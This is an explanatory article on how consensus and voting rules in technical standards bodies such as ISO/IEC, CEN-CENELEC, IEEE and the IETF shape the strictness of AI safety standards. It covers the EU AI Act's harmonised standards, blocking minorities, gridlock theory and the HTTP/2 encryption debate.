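# Consensus rules in technical standards bodies and their effect on AI safety standards

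## What standards bodies do and why AI safety law relies on them

A technical standard is a document that describes an agreed way of making, testing, labelling or managing something. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) define it as a document "established by consensus and approved by a recognized body" that provides rules, guidelines or characteristics for common and repeated use. Roberts and Ziosi, in *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?*, prefer this definition to a wider one that also covers the rules of business consortia and open-source communities. For ISO and IEC, consensus means general agreement without sustained opposition on substantial issues from an important part of the interests concerned. It need not be unanimous, and other bodies use other tests.

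Some standards need little or no enforcement because everyone gains by matching everyone else. Cihon (2019), in *Standards for AI Governance*, gives the examples of Wi-Fi connections and the dimensions of shipping containers. With pollution, a firm that cuts its emissions bears the cost while its neighbours enjoy the benefit, so each firm does better by ignoring the standard unless someone outside rewards or compels it. Safety measures for AI mostly resemble the pollution case. Roberts and Ziosi found comparatively little demand for standards that make AI systems work together, but considerable effort on standards meant to make them safer or to reconcile the rules of different countries.

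This difference affects how easily a committee can reach consensus. Engineers who disagree about the pitch of a screw thread usually still want a common thread, so each has a reason to compromise. But a company that expects a testing requirement to cost it money may be content if the committee never agrees.

### Who writes standards

Most industrial standards come from private organisations that are neither regulators nor firms. *The Role of Firms in Industrial Standards Setting*, by Yates and Murphy, describes their technical committees as consisting mainly of engineers, many of whom work for companies with a stake in the outcome. Early standardisers argued over whether to admit people from such companies. They decided to admit them, partly because manufacturers were unlikely to adopt voluntary rules they had not helped write, but to balance them against other interests. The American Society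 for Testing Materials, founded in 1902, did not let producers' representatives outnumber those of consumers and independent experts combined.

Membership differs between standards bodies. The members of ISO, IEC and the European bodies CEN and CENELEC are national standards bodies, one per country. Companies, public authorities and civil society groups join a national committee, usually for a fee, and that committee decides the country's vote and comments. It can also appoint experts to the drafting groups. Pouget, Holtman and Emborg (2022), in *Standard Setting*, note that CEN and CENELEC do not pay these experts, and that a code of conduct obliges them to work for the benefit of Europe as a whole, even when their employer would prefer otherwise. In other standards bodies, individuals or companies take part directly.

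The bodies that matter most for AI and for the software it runs on are these:

- ISO and IEC write standards for most branches of industry and share a joint committee for information technology, JTC 1, whose subcommittee SC 42 handles AI.
- CEN and CENELEC, two of the three organisations that the EU recognises as writers of European standards, set up the joint committee JTC 21 in June 2021 to write AI standards, including those for the EU's AI Act.
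- ETSI, the European Telecommunications Standards Institute, is the third recognised European organisation and works on telecommunications and other digital technology.
- The IETF (Internet Engineering Task Force) writes the protocols that carry internet traffic, and its participants act as individuals.
- The W3C (World Wide Web Consortium) is a membership organisation that writes standards for the web, among them guidelines on accessibility.
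- The IEEE, a professional association of engineers, has a standards arm best known for Ethernet and Wi-Fi, which has also published a standard on bias in algorithms.
- The ITU (International Telecommunication Union) is the United Nations agency for telecommunications, and its AI standards deal mostly with the use of AI in networks.

### How a voluntary document comes to bind

Published standards are voluntary, but customers and governments can make compliance a condition of doing business. A large buyer can refuse suppliers who lack a certificate, a contract can make meeting a standard a condition of delivery, and a government can do the same when it buys equipment. Firms sometimes pay a lot for certification. Cihon reports that in 2017 there were more than 360,000 certifications to ISO 14001, the environmental management standard, across 171 countries, and that certification could cost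 more than $100,000 per facility.

The World Trade Organization's agreement on technical barriers to trade also encourages countries to base their technical regulations on international standards where these exist, though it allows wide exceptions. Legislators can write a standard into law. The Franklin Institute in Philadelphia published voluntary guidelines on steam boilers in 1836, after a series of riverboat explosions, and the guidelines became legal regulations in 1852.

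Commercial pressures to adopt standards look weaker for AI than legal pressure. Roberts and Ziosi interviewed 50 experts on AI standards, who said uptake of international standards was generally low, with a few exceptions such as ISO/IEC 42001, which covers managing AI within an organisation. Because companies in every sector use the same general-purpose models, no single group of large customers has the leverage over AI developers that a supermarket chain has over its suppliers.

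### From a legal duty to a presumption of conformity

The EU's AI Act sets deliberately abstract requirements for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, law enforcement or critical infrastructure, and relies on technical standards to make them specific, according to *Making digital regulation work* (2025). For example, a provider must reduce a system's remaining risk to a level "judged to be acceptable", but the Act doesn't say who should judge this or how to estimate the risk. EU product law has worked this way since 1985, with legislators setting the essential requirements and standards bodies supplying the technical detail. This gives legislators access to expertise they lack and lets committees update a standard without reopening the law.

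A harmonised standard, meaning a European standard written at the European Commission's request to support an EU law, goes through seven steps.

1. The Commission issues a standardisation request, which names the legal provisions to cover and a delivery date. For the AI Act it did so in 2023 and issued an amended request in 2025. The European Commission lists ten areas: risk management, data governance and quality, logging, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity, quality management and conformity assessment.
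2. Working groups of JTC 21 draft the text. A draft moves on when the experts agree, unanimously if possible and by consensus if not. Commission officials attend as observers and explain the law, but have no vote.
3. The draft goes out for public enquiry. National standards bodies vote and send in comments, which often contradict one another. The working group can look for a compromise, reject a comment or cut the disputed passage, and after enough cuts the standard may no longer cover everything the Commission requested.
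4. The national bodies hold a formal vote, under weighted thresholds, to accept or reject the revised text. A rejection can lead to another round of drafting.
5. CEN and CENELEC publish the standard. It has no special legal force yet.
6. The Commission assesses it against the Act and the request. Its checklist covers, among other things, whether the wording leaves room for arbitrary choices and whether other people could reproduce the tests.
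7. If satisfied, the Commission cites the standard in the EU's Official Journal.

Citation brings the presumption of conformity, which means authorities must presume that a provider who follows the standard meets the legal requirements it covers. The burden of proving otherwise falls on the authorities. A provider may show compliance in some other way, but must then defend its own method. Bisconti and Galisai (2026), in *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union*, call this shift in the burden of evidence decisive for AI, because without it every provider would have to devise its own proof of adequacy and every assessor would have to judge each one from scratch.

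EN 18286, on quality management systems, was the first AI Act standard to gain legal effect. CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July 2026, and Digital Policy Alert dates its legal effect to 14 October, after the Commission decided to cite it. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) links it to Article 17 of the Act, which requires providers of high-risk AI systems to run a quality management system. The EU amended the Act in 2026 after its standards had fallen behind schedule. The Act will take full effect only in 2028, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025).

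The European Commission has less control over the content of standards than the list of steps might suggest. Replying to an inquiry by the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, it accepted that it must monitor the drafting in detail and check the final text. It also stated that it has no power to interfere with the technical substance of a standard that meets the legal requirements. It can refuse a standard, as it did in effect with ISO/IEC 42001, which it judged unsuitable for Article 17 because the standard and the Act rest on different ideas of risk. The Act also lets it write its own "common specifications" where standards are missing or inadequate. Member states and the European Parliament can formally object to a standard after it is cited, and the Commission then decides whether to keep, restrict or withdraw the reference.

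These are powers to stop or replace a text. When either of two measures would satisfy the Act, the committee's choice between them stands, so its decision rule helps determine what the law requires in practice.

The harmonised standards now in preparation cover only high-risk systems. For general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots, the EU relies on a code of practice, which does not give a presumption of conformity.

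### What a safety measure looks like inside a standard

A single verb can determine whether a measure in a standard is binding. Bisconti and Galisai explain that, by convention, "shall" marks a requirement, "should" a recommendation, "may" a permission and "can" a possibility. Placement also matters, because an "informative" annex contains only guidance. CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18286* (2025), the public enquiry draft of the quality management standard, put the procedures for consulting people about risks to their fundamental rights in an informative annex.

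The most common measure in the AI standards so far is probably the management procedure, a rule about how an organisation conducts its work. The same draft has clauses on the responsibilities of top management, staff competence, control of suppliers, monitoring after release and the reporting of serious incidents. A documentation duty requires the provider to keep a record that someone else can check. Bisconti and Galisai suggest requiring providers to record where their training data came from and to keep tamper-resistant logs of safety-relevant functions. For a system that can act through other software, the log would list which tools it called and with what parameters.

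A test method specifies how the provider should measure something. Measurement is harder for AI than for steel because the same model can give different answers to the same input. Bisconti and Galisai therefore propose that laboratories repeat a test under controlled variations and report how much the results vary. They also suggest adversarial testing, in which a team independent of the developers tries to make the system misbehave.

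A test method does not have to include a pass mark, which requires a numerical limit. In food safety, which Pouget and colleagues use as a comparison, a standard can limit the lead in a food to a set number of parts per million, and a laboratory can check a sample without judging what is safe. They think similar limits are unlikely in the AI Act standards, because AI systems are too varied and experience with them is too short. Bisconti and Galisai reach the same conclusion for a different reason. An error rate that people would tolerate in content moderation would be unacceptable in medical diagnosis, so they would leave thresholds to sector-specific standards.

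Finally, a ban forbids a practice or product outright. The EU has put its main AI prohibitions in the Act itself, but a standard could still contain narrower ones, such as a clause that a provider shall not release a system while a known hazard has no tested control.

These forms differ in what compliance proves. A company can follow every procedure and file every document and still sell a system that fails too often. A numerical limit rules this out, but only if the committee chose the right number and the test measures the right thing. A badly chosen limit can be worse than none, because it gives legal cover to any system that passes.

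### What counts as bias in a decision rule

Technical argument rarely leaves only one possible standard. Cihon, drawing on the political scientists Tim Büthe and Walter Mattli, points out that sound technical reasoning can support several versions of the same standard, each with different winners and losers. The standards body's decision rule helps determine which version is adopted.

A decision rule is biased if the measures it lets through differ repeatedly, and in the same direction, from those that most participants, or the people affected, would choose, so one disappointing vote is not enough to establish bias.

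A consensus rule may lead to too little protection or too much. Suppose any three of ten delegations can block a proposal, and seven want to require that outside experts attack a system before its release. If the other three object, the clause fails, and there may be too little protection. Now suppose the clause is already in force, and experience has convinced seven delegations that it is expensive and useless. If the other three still defend it, the clause survives, and there may be too much protection. In both cases the rule favours whatever already exists, so its effect on safety depends on the default outcome, meaning what applies if the delegations don't agree: no standard, the old standard, or the bare text of a law.

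The definition has two yardsticks because they can give different results. If most committee members work for AI developers, a rule that faithfully follows the majority will show no gap by the first yardstick and perhaps a large one by the second. The remedy would then be to change the committee's membership, because a new voting rule would still count the same people's votes.

A missing measure isn't always a sign of bias, either. A committee may omit a numerical limit because a minority blocked it or because no member knew what the number should be, and the published standard looks the same in both cases. Outsiders to the European process seldom can tell which happened, because they seldom know what participants proposed and who opposed it. CEN and CENELEC restrict their working documents to the bodies that take part, and their code of conduct bars participants from revealing one another's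 identity or affiliation without consent when they use information from outside the official minutes. In November 2026, Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho called on the Commission to make the process more open (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

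## The decision rules and how votes are counted

A committee usually has to agree that a draft standard is ready before the members of the standards body vote on it. ISO and IEC define consensus without a numerical threshold, so someone has to judge whether opposition within the committee is serious enough to prevent it. The vote has exact thresholds, and details such as how abstentions are treated can reverse the result.

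### Agreement in the working group and the later ballot

In ISO, IEC, CEN and CENELEC, the experts who draft a standard in a working group act in a personal capacity, while the national standards bodies that appoint them vote on it. A researcher can help write a clause on adversarial testing, defend it for two years and then see their own country vote against the draft. CEN-CENELEC's *Internal Regulations Part 2* (2026) advises experts to know their national position, to reduce the risk of a later rejection.

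An objection also carries different weight at each stage. Part 1 of the ISO/IEC Directives (ISO/IEC, 2026) describes sustained opposition as a view that an important part of the interests concerned maintains at minuted meetings. The committee's leaders must try in good faith to resolve it, but they don't have to succeed, so it is not a veto. If they doubt that a revised draft has consensus, they may treat approval by two thirds of the participating members voting as sufficient. CEN and CENELEC accept a majority of members in the same situation. Once the draft goes to a ballot, sustained opposition counts only through votes. A consumer association with observer status has no vote, so it must win its point during drafting or persuade national bodies to vote its way.

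National bodies are supposed to represent their whole country when they vote. CEN's *Enquiry/Formal Vote*, a guidance page for members, asks each member to reflect the balance of national opinion among industry, public authorities and civil society, and to abstain if these groups can't agree. ISO/IEC also encourage abstention in this case. If a country's manufacturers support an AI standard and its trade unions oppose it, the vote count may therefore not reflect their dispute.

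CEN also discourages members from changing their position between the public enquiry and the formal vote. A member that approved the enquiry draft should reject the final text only if the draft has changed substantially or the consultant who assesses harmonised standards has assessed the text negatively. When an inconsistent vote defeats a draft, the committee's secretary discusses with the member whether it should change its position. If the member refuses, CEN's technical board decides what to do.

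### ISO and IEC

ISO and IEC now share a single rulebook. ISO (2026) announced in May that the rulebook would take effect on 5 October and replace several supplements, including the one for JTC 1, the parent committee of the AI subcommittee SC 42. In joint committees each country has one vote, so Malta's vote counts as much as China's. If a country has separate members in ISO and IEC, the two must send a single delegation.

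A national body chooses its status in each committee. Participating members, or P-members, have to vote and contribute to meetings, while observers receive the documents and may comment. A country can also stay out of the committee altogether. Every national body may nevertheless vote on the enquiry draft and on the final draft, and an International Standard has to meet the same two conditions in both ballots:

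- At least two thirds of the votes cast by participating members are in favour.
- No more than one quarter of all votes cast, including those of countries outside the committee, are negative.

If only participating members vote, the one-quarter limit makes the two-thirds test redundant, because a draft with at most 25 per cent of votes against it has at least 75 per cent in favour. When other countries vote too, the two-thirds test prevents them from pushing through a draft that more than a third of the voting participating members oppose.

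Less important decisions need less support. Most committee business needs a simple majority of the participating members who vote. The chair cannot vote, and members cannot vote by proxy. A question that looks uncontroversial is approved after four weeks unless a participating member objects, which forces a vote. A new project needs a two-thirds majority, and four or five of the members in favour, depending on the committee's size, must also nominate experts. A country that wants a standard on AI incident reporting therefore has to find others willing to work on it.

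ISO and IEC use Technical Specifications for subjects still under development, among other purposes. A Technical Specification requires approval by two thirds of the participating members voting, but it is not subject to the one-quarter limit on negative votes that applies to International Standards. A disputed method for testing AI systems could therefore fail as an International Standard and still be published as a Technical Specification with the same votes.

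Each ballot covers the whole text, and ISO/IEC do not let a national body make a yes vote conditional on changes to a passage. A country that objects to one clause on human oversight therefore has to decide whether the clause is bad enough to justify rejecting the whole draft. At the enquiry stage, it can vote yes and submit comments in the hope of improving the draft, but the final ballot allows no further technical changes.

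### CEN and CENELEC

The European bodies, CEN and CENELEC, both weight votes by country but use different formulas. To approve a European standard, CEN requires at least 55 per cent of the votes cast to be in favour, from countries with at least 65 per cent of the total population of the countries voting. CENELEC requires a simple majority of the votes cast and at least 71 per cent of the weighted votes, using fixed weights that run from 3 for Malta and Iceland to 29 for the largest countries. Germany counts for about 145 times as much as Malta in CEN's population test, but less than ten times as much in CENELEC's weighting. A joint committee such as JTC 21 assigns each project to one of the two bodies, whose formula then applies.

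For standards that the European Commission has requested, such as those for the AI Act, the two bodies count the votes twice, once for all 34 members and once for only the "Blue-type" members, currently the national bodies of the 27 EU countries, Norway and Iceland. CEN's *Voting policy* explains that the rules changed to comply with a 2022 amendment to the EU's regulation on standardisation.

The Blue members have the final say. If they approve a standard that the full membership rejects, CEN or CENELEC adopts it. If the full membership approves it and the Blue members do not, the technical committee discusses the matter and advises the technical board, which looks for consensus. If the board cannot reach consensus, its Blue members decide by weighted vote. The United Kingdom has the third-largest population in CEN and can vote on an AI Act standard, but it cannot overturn the Blue members'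 decision. For standards that the Commission has not requested, the Blue count is used only if the full membership has rejected the text.

Under the weights in CEN-CENELEC's annexes, three countries can be enough to stop a requested standard. If all 29 Blue members vote, Germany and France have 33.3 per cent of the population, which is too little to block a CEN draft. Adding Austria raises the share to 35.3 per cent, which is enough. The three could not block the draft in the count of all members, so it would go to the technical board, where they could block it again if no country changed its position.

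Small countries can block a CEN draft if enough of them vote against it. Fourteen votes against out of 29 leave the draft short of the 55 per cent it needs, and the 14 least populous Blue members together have less than a tenth of the Blue population. In CENELEC, at least four countries are needed to block a draft by weight. Germany, France, Italy and Austria together have 97 of the 333 Blue weights, just over the 29 per cent required.

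### IEEE and ANSI

IEEE's standards arm, IEEE SA, forms a separate balloting group for each standard. Interested people or organisations who have paid the relevant fees can join until voting begins. IEEE SA's *Standards Board Operations Manual* requires that at least 75 per cent of the group return a ballot and that abstentions make up less than 30 per cent of the ballots returned. It also requires that, counting only yes votes and no votes with comments, at least 75 per cent are yes.

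The balloting group consists of either individuals or organisations. In a ballot of individuals, each person has one vote, so five employees of the same AI company could have five votes. The balloting rules do not limit how many voters can come from one employer, although committees must report signs that one organisation dominates. In a ballot of organisations, each company has one vote, and its representative must declare that the company is not knowingly funding another voter to influence the result.

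IEEE also limits each interest category, such as producers or users, to one third of the balloting group. A group of 30 can therefore include up to ten producers. They could not approve a standard alone, but eight of them could block one, because eight no votes out of 30 bring approval below 75 per cent. If AI developers filled the producer category, they could defeat a draft that required costly outside testing. Users could likewise defeat a draft that let developers certify themselves, if enough users had joined.

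When a no vote at IEEE comes with comments that the drafters haven't resolved, IEEE sends the objection and the drafters' reply to the whole balloting group, whose members can then change their votes. The drafters have some influence over which objections count, because the working group or a part of it answers the comments. If that group finds all of a voter's objections out of scope and explains why, IEEE may treat the vote as a no without comment, which does not count against approval. The group must justify this to the committee that reviews the ballot.

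The American National Standards Institute (ANSI) accredits standards developers in the United States and sets the procedures they must follow. In February, ANSI (2026) confirmed that the 2025 edition of its Essential Requirements was still in effect. The requirements define consensus as agreement by more than a simple majority, though not necessarily by everyone, and let each developer choose its own test. One example they give is a vote in which a majority of the voting group takes part and at least two thirds of those voting, excluding abstentions, approve.

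### ITU-T, the W3C and the IETF

A single objection can matter much more in the remaining bodies. ITU-T, the standards sector of the ITU, publishes its standards as "Recommendations". A Recommendation with regulatory or policy implications goes through the traditional approval process, in which one government can block it by opposing it at the deciding meeting. More technical texts go through the alternative approval process, in which it takes two governments to block a text that reaches a meeting. A Recommendation on how states should supervise AI would probably go through the traditional process.

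Under the W3C Process, a group has consensus when a substantial number of its participants support a decision and nobody registers a formal objection. If a group resorts to voting, each member organisation has one vote, however many employees it sends. An objector can delay a decision but can't block it permanently, because a council hears the objection and may overrule it.

IETF working groups do not hold formal votes. Anyone can join a group's mailing list, so there is no fixed electorate, and the chairs judge whether the group has dealt with objections. The IETF's steering group holds a ballot on the finished document. Its members, called area directors, can vote "yes" or "no objection", abstain, or enter a "discuss", which holds up the document until the issue is settled. A standard needs at least one "yes", a "yes" or "no objection" from two thirds of the directors who haven't recused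 themselves, and no outstanding "discuss". If a director refuses to withdraw a "discuss", the others can use an alternative ballot to override it.

### One result under several rules

Suppose 30 participating members, each with one vote, vote on a standard for testing AI systems. Eighteen vote yes, eight vote no and give technical reasons, and four abstain. Excluding abstentions, 69 per cent of the 26 votes are in favour and 31 per cent are against.

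ISO and IEC would reject this draft because more than a quarter of the votes are negative, even though it passes their two-thirds test. They would, however, approve it as a Technical Specification. IEEE would reject it because its 69 per cent approval is below the required 75 per cent, although everyone returned a ballot and only 13 per cent abstained. A developer using ANSI's example voting rule would approve it.

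In CEN, whether the draft passes depends on which countries voted no. Suppose 30 of its 34 members took part and eight voted no. The draft passes the 55 per cent test. If the eight are CEN's least populous members, it also easily passes the population test. If they include Germany, France and Italy, it fails the population test in the count of all members, whichever countries make up the other five.

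ISO and IEC do not count abstentions as votes cast. If they did, support would be 18 out of 30, or 60 per cent, and the draft would also fail the two-thirds test. Under the actual rule, the draft would fail even if all four abstainers voted for it, because eight votes against out of 30 is 27 per cent, still above the one-quarter limit. Its supporters would do better to persuade two opponents to abstain. The result would then be 18 to 6, with exactly one quarter against, and the draft would pass at both ISO/IEC and IEEE.

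A national body can abstain with little consequence. ISO and IEC can reduce a participating member to observer status if it fails to vote, but an abstention counts as taking part. At IEEE, large numbers of abstentions can block a draft. Nine abstentions in a group of 30 would invalidate the ballot, even if the other 21 members all voted yes.

ISO/IEC leave negative votes without technical comments out of the count, so two such votes would change the outcome in the same way as two extra abstentions. IEEE SA likewise disregards a negative vote without comment when it calculates approval. CEN-CENELEC requires members to justify a negative vote, but its counting rules do not provide for discarding one that lacks a justification.

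The requirement that a no vote have technical reasons could cause trouble for some objections to AI standards. A national body might vote no because a standard for hiring software gives applicants too little protection against discrimination. If it proposes a different error measure, its comment is plainly technical, but others may dispute that if it argues that no error rate would make the practice acceptable. When comments are not clearly technical, the committee's secretary has to contact the national body within two weeks of the ballot, and any dispute they can't settle goes to the technical management board.

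The result also depends on the assumption that all voters are participating members. Suppose six national bodies from outside the committee join the ISO/IEC ballot and all vote yes. Support among participating members is still 69 per cent, but the eight noes are now exactly one quarter of the 32 votes. The draft therefore passes because of votes from national bodies that may have had no part in writing it.

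### The rules compared

The blocking figures for ISO/IEC, IEEE and ANSI assume that 30 votes are cast and, for ISO/IEC, that participating members cast all of them. The figures for CEN and CENELEC assume that all 29 Blue members vote on a standard requested by the Commission.

| Body | Rule | Who votes | Smallest blocking minority |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC, International Standard | Two thirds of participating members' votes in favour, and no more than one quarter of all votes negative | National bodies, one vote per country in joint committees | 8 of 30 |
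| ISO/IEC, Technical Specification | Two thirds in favour | Participating members | 11 of 30 |
| CEN | 55% of votes, from countries with 65% of the voting countries' population | National bodies, with the Blue members decisive | 3 countries with over 35% of the population, or any 14 |
| CENELEC | Simple majority of votes, and 71% of weighted votes | National bodies, with the Blue members decisive | 4 countries with over 29% of the weights, or any 15 |
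| IEEE SA | 75% return, under 30% abstentions, 75% approval | Individuals or organisations, one vote each | 8 of 30, if they give reasons |
| ANSI-accredited developers | Set by each developer; ANSI's example is a majority taking part and two thirds in favour | The developer's voting group | 11 of 30 under ANSI's example |
| ITU-T | No opposition (traditional process), or at most one opposing government (alternative process) | Governments at the deciding meeting | 1 government, or 2 |
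| W3C | Substantial support and no formal objection | Group participants; one vote per member organisation if a group votes | 1 objector, unless the council overrules |
| IETF working group | Rough consensus, judged by the chairs | No formal vote | No fixed number |
| IETF steering group | At least one yes, two thirds yes or no objection, and no outstanding "discuss" | Area directors | 1 director, unless colleagues override |

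## How a blocking minority fixes the level of protection

The counting rules determine how many opponents it takes to stop a draft. If a draft fails, the level of protection depends on what applies in its place. If a standard for testing AI systems fails and no law requires testing, companies can skip the tests. If a strict law already applies, companies still have to obey it, but with less guidance. Economists and political scientists have studied the effect of such fallbacks since the 1960s, mainly in legislatures and local budgets.

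### The cost of deciding and the cost of being outvoted

*A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions* (Buchanan and Tullock, 1962) argues that each member of a group would weigh two costs if they had to choose a voting rule before knowing what they would be voting on.

External costs are the losses a member expects to suffer from other people's actions. They are highest when any single member can act for the whole group. Buchanan and Tullock imagine a town where any resident can order repairs to their own street at public expense. A resident who orders repairs gets most of the benefit but pays a small part of the bill, so the town spends too much on roads. External costs fall as more people have to agree, and they reach zero under unanimity because nobody has to accept a decision that harms them.

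Decision costs are the time and effort of reaching agreement. They rise slowly at first as more members must agree, because a group that needs only some of its members can turn to someone else when one of them asks too much. Near unanimity, the group needs almost everyone's consent, so each member can gain by holding out. Buchanan and Tullock expect agreement to be almost impossible in a large group under these conditions, and they count the bargains that people never make as part of the cost.

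Suppose a group has N members, and Nₐ of them must agree to a decision. As Nₐ rises, external costs, C(Nₐ), fall and decision costs, D(Nₐ), increase. A rational member chooses K, the value of Nₐ that minimizes C + D. Buchanan and Tullock explain in *The Rule of Unanimity* that K would equal N if decision costs were zero. In *The Costs of Decision-Making*, they point out that dictatorship would be the most efficient rule if only decision costs mattered.

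The best threshold depends on the subject. When a group can take away something its members already own, each member will want protection close to a veto. Buchanan and Tullock's example is a zoning board that may need the consent of nearly all the neighbours before it changes the permitted use of a plot of land. For fire hazards or places where mosquitoes breed, doing nothing is harmful, so members will accept a lower threshold.

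People can disagree about which of these an AI safety measure resembles. A company required to open its models to outside testers may see the requirement as an intrusion on its property, while a job applicant rejected by faulty hiring software may compare it to a fire regulation. But Buchanan and Tullock's calculation covers only people who have a vote, and the applicant usually has none. A unanimity rule ensures that the committee's decisions harm none of its members, but it doesn't protect outsiders who are harmed when the committee fails to decide.

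### The default outcome and the power to propose

*Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (Romer and Rosenthal, 1978) adds the default outcome to the analysis. In its model, an official who wants to spend as much as possible proposes a budget, and voters can only accept or reject it. If a majority rejects it, spending goes to a fallback level that the law fixes in advance.

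Voters compare the proposal with the fallback, so a bad fallback makes them accept proposals they would otherwise reject. If the fallback is no money for schools, most will vote for a budget well above the one they would have chosen. If the fallback is a modest but tolerable budget, they are more willing to refuse. The median voter is the one in the middle when everyone is lined up by preferred budget. Romer and Rosenthal prove that, as long as the fallback is below what this voter wants, lowering it never reduces the budget the official can get passed and may increase it.

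A large majority of voters may therefore be better off if the official can raise some tax without asking them, because the official can then no longer threaten them with closed schools. Romer and Rosenthal call this result paradoxical. They suggest testing the model in Oregon, where school boards needed voters' approval to spend more than a legal maximum. That maximum depended on what each district had spent in 1916, so it varied widely for reasons that had little to do with current needs.

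The model assumes a single vote in which everyone takes part, a proposer who knows what every voter wants, and no trading of votes. Standards committees differ in most of these respects. National standards bodies can send comments before the last ballot, and the drafters can try again after a defeat. But the final ISO/IEC ballot closely resembles the model, because members can only approve or reject the text as it stands.

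### An example with nine members

Suppose nine members are writing a standard for testing AI systems, and the strictness of any text can be measured from 0 (no standard) to 9. The first member prefers a strictness of 1, the second prefers 2, and so on up to 9. Each member votes yes on a proposed text if it is at least as close to their preference as the alternative, and no otherwise.

Under a simple majority, five votes are enough to change the existing level. The members can change any level except 5. If the level is 6, members 1 to 5 will vote to lower it to 5. If it is already 5, only four members want a stricter level and only four want a laxer one.

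If six of the nine members must agree to a change, the members can't change levels 4, 5 or 6. At level 4, for example, the five members who prefer 5 or higher want a stricter text but are one vote short. Under unanimity, the members can't change any level from 1 to 9, because each is somebody's favourite.

Political scientists use the term "gridlock interval" for the range of levels that no sufficient majority can change. When *k* of *n* members must agree and *k* is more than half of *n*, the interval runs from the preference of member *n* − *k* + 1 to that of member *k*, counting from the most lenient. ISO/IEC's limit of one quarter negative votes would require seven of the nine to vote yes if nobody abstained, so the interval would run from 3 to 7. A lecture on MIT OpenCourseWare, following the political scientist Keith Krehbiel, applies the idea to the US Congress. It concludes, among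 other things, that the amount of legislation depends on the width of the interval and that moderate existing policies are hard to change.

The table gives the levels that could replace various defaults. Which of them the committee adopts depends on who makes the proposal.

| Default outcome | Simple majority (5 of 9) | Six of nine | Unanimity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no standard) | 1 to 9 | 1 to 8 | 1 to 2 |
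| 3 | 4 to 7 | 4 to 5 | No change |
| 5 | No change | No change | No change |
| 7 | 3 to 6 | 5 to 6 | No change |
| 9 (a strict law) | 1 to 8 | 3 to 8 | No change |

If there is no standard yet (level 0), unanimity allows nothing stricter than 2. The most lenient member prefers 1, which is equally far from 0 and 2, so this member would rather have no standard than anything above 2. Under the six-of-nine rule, the strictest possible result is 8, because the supporters need the vote of the member who prefers 4, which is equally far from 0 and 8.

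Now suppose a law already sets the level at 9 and stays in force unless the committee agrees on something else. Under unanimity, the strictest member can block any change, so the level stays at 9. The nine members and the voting rule are the same as before, but the result is now 9 instead of at most 2. A veto therefore helps the members who want the least protection when the default is no standard, and those who want the most when the default is a strict law.

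A weak standard can be a bigger obstacle to strict protection than no standard. Under the six-of-nine rule, a drafter who wants the strictest possible text can get level 8 if there is no standard, but only level 5 if there is already one at level 3. The member who prefers level 4 would accept a much stricter text if the alternative were no standard, but has much less reason to compromise if the alternative is level 3.

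By the same reasoning, a very strict legal default can lead to a weak standard if the drafter is lenient. With a default of 9 and the six-of-nine rule, a lenient drafter can bring the level down to 3, because the member who prefers 6 finds 3 and 9 equally bad. With a default of 7, the drafter can't go below 5. Legislators who set a strict default to protect the public may therefore get a weaker standard than a moderate default would have produced, unless the committee's rule is close to unanimity.

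Real committees are harder to describe with one number because a standard has many clauses, and a country may accept a stricter test in return for a longer deadline. A strict requirement may also protect nobody if it measures the wrong thing. Researchers testing theories of gridlock also find it hard to measure where existing policies lie on the scale.

The default is especially uncertain under the EU's AI Act because the Act doesn't define an "acceptable" level of risk. A cautious company may expect the legal text alone to be stricter than almost any standard. Another may expect little enforcement, see the same text as one of the most lenient options, and prefer its vague wording. Legislators can also change the default while the committee is still working, as the EU did when it postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems.

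### Encryption in HTTP/2

HTTP is the protocol that browsers use to fetch web pages, and TLS encrypts the connection. When the IETF began work on a faster version, HTTP/2, it started from SPDY, an existing protocol whose implementations required TLS. *Strengthening HTTP* (Nottingham, 2014), written by the working group's chair, explains that some participants wanted to use HTTP/2 without encryption. The group therefore left the question of whether to require encryption out of its charter and draft, on the understanding that software developers would decide.

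In 2013 Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the US National Security Agency (NSA), revealed how extensively governments were monitoring internet traffic. At a meeting that August, the working group found strong consensus for using more encryption on the web. By November, Nottingham (2013) had narrowed the main proposals to three:

- Encrypt connections to ordinary "http" addresses where possible, without checking that the server is genuine.
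- Encrypt the same connections and also check the server.
- On the open internet, use HTTP/2 only with "https" addresses.

Nottingham recommended the last of these options. Browser makers supported it, it required no new mechanism, and the group could add the weaker form of encryption later if necessary. But it could take effect without adding a requirement to the specification, which would still explain how to use HTTP/2 unencrypted.

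Opponents of a mandatory rule had various reasons. The first that Stenberg (2015) lists in *tls in http2* is the wish to inspect traffic, for example in schools and prisons or with antivirus software. Others thought that small devices could not handle the extra work, that certificates cost too much, or that the system for issuing them was unreliable. In an email that Nottingham answered in August 2013, Eliot Lear of Cisco warned that a requirement could reduce security by getting people used to ignoring certificate warnings. According to Stenberg, there were enough opponents to prevent consensus, and because earlier versions of HTTP had not required TLS, the group left it optional.

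Members who would not accept mandatory encryption did accept strict conditions on optional encryption. HTTP/2 connections that use TLS must use version 1.2 or later, disable TLS compression, and meet minimum standards for keys and ciphers.

The developers of Firefox and Chrome had told the group throughout that their browsers would use HTTP/2 only over TLS. Microsoft intended to support unencrypted connections too, but its first test version did not. When Stenberg wrote in March 2015, no publicly released browser supported unencrypted HTTP/2. The group could not agree to require encryption, but the decisions of a few companies meant that websites had to encrypt to use the faster protocol for ordinary browsing.

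Nottingham had argued that this was the right approach. A requirement in the standard would have shut out network operators, makers of corporate firewalls and others who relied on reading traffic, and they might have stayed with the old version or found more harmful ways around the new one. Nobody can know whether they would have. The browsers' policy showed that websites would accept compulsory encryption in exchange for speed, at least when the most popular browsers offered no alternative.

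Encrypted connections later became the norm, accounting for 95 to 99 per cent of page visits in Chrome as of 2020, according to Engadget's *Google Chrome will finally default to secure HTTPS connections starting in April*. HTTP/2 explains only part of this, since certificates also became cheap or free. Thompson, Acer and colleagues (2025), of the Chrome security team, announced that from October 2026 the browser would ask users for permission before first opening any public site without HTTPS. The weaker form of encryption that the group had debated was less successful. Nottingham and Thomson (2017) described it in an experimental specification, *Opportunistic Security for HTTP/2*, which the IETF now classes as historic.

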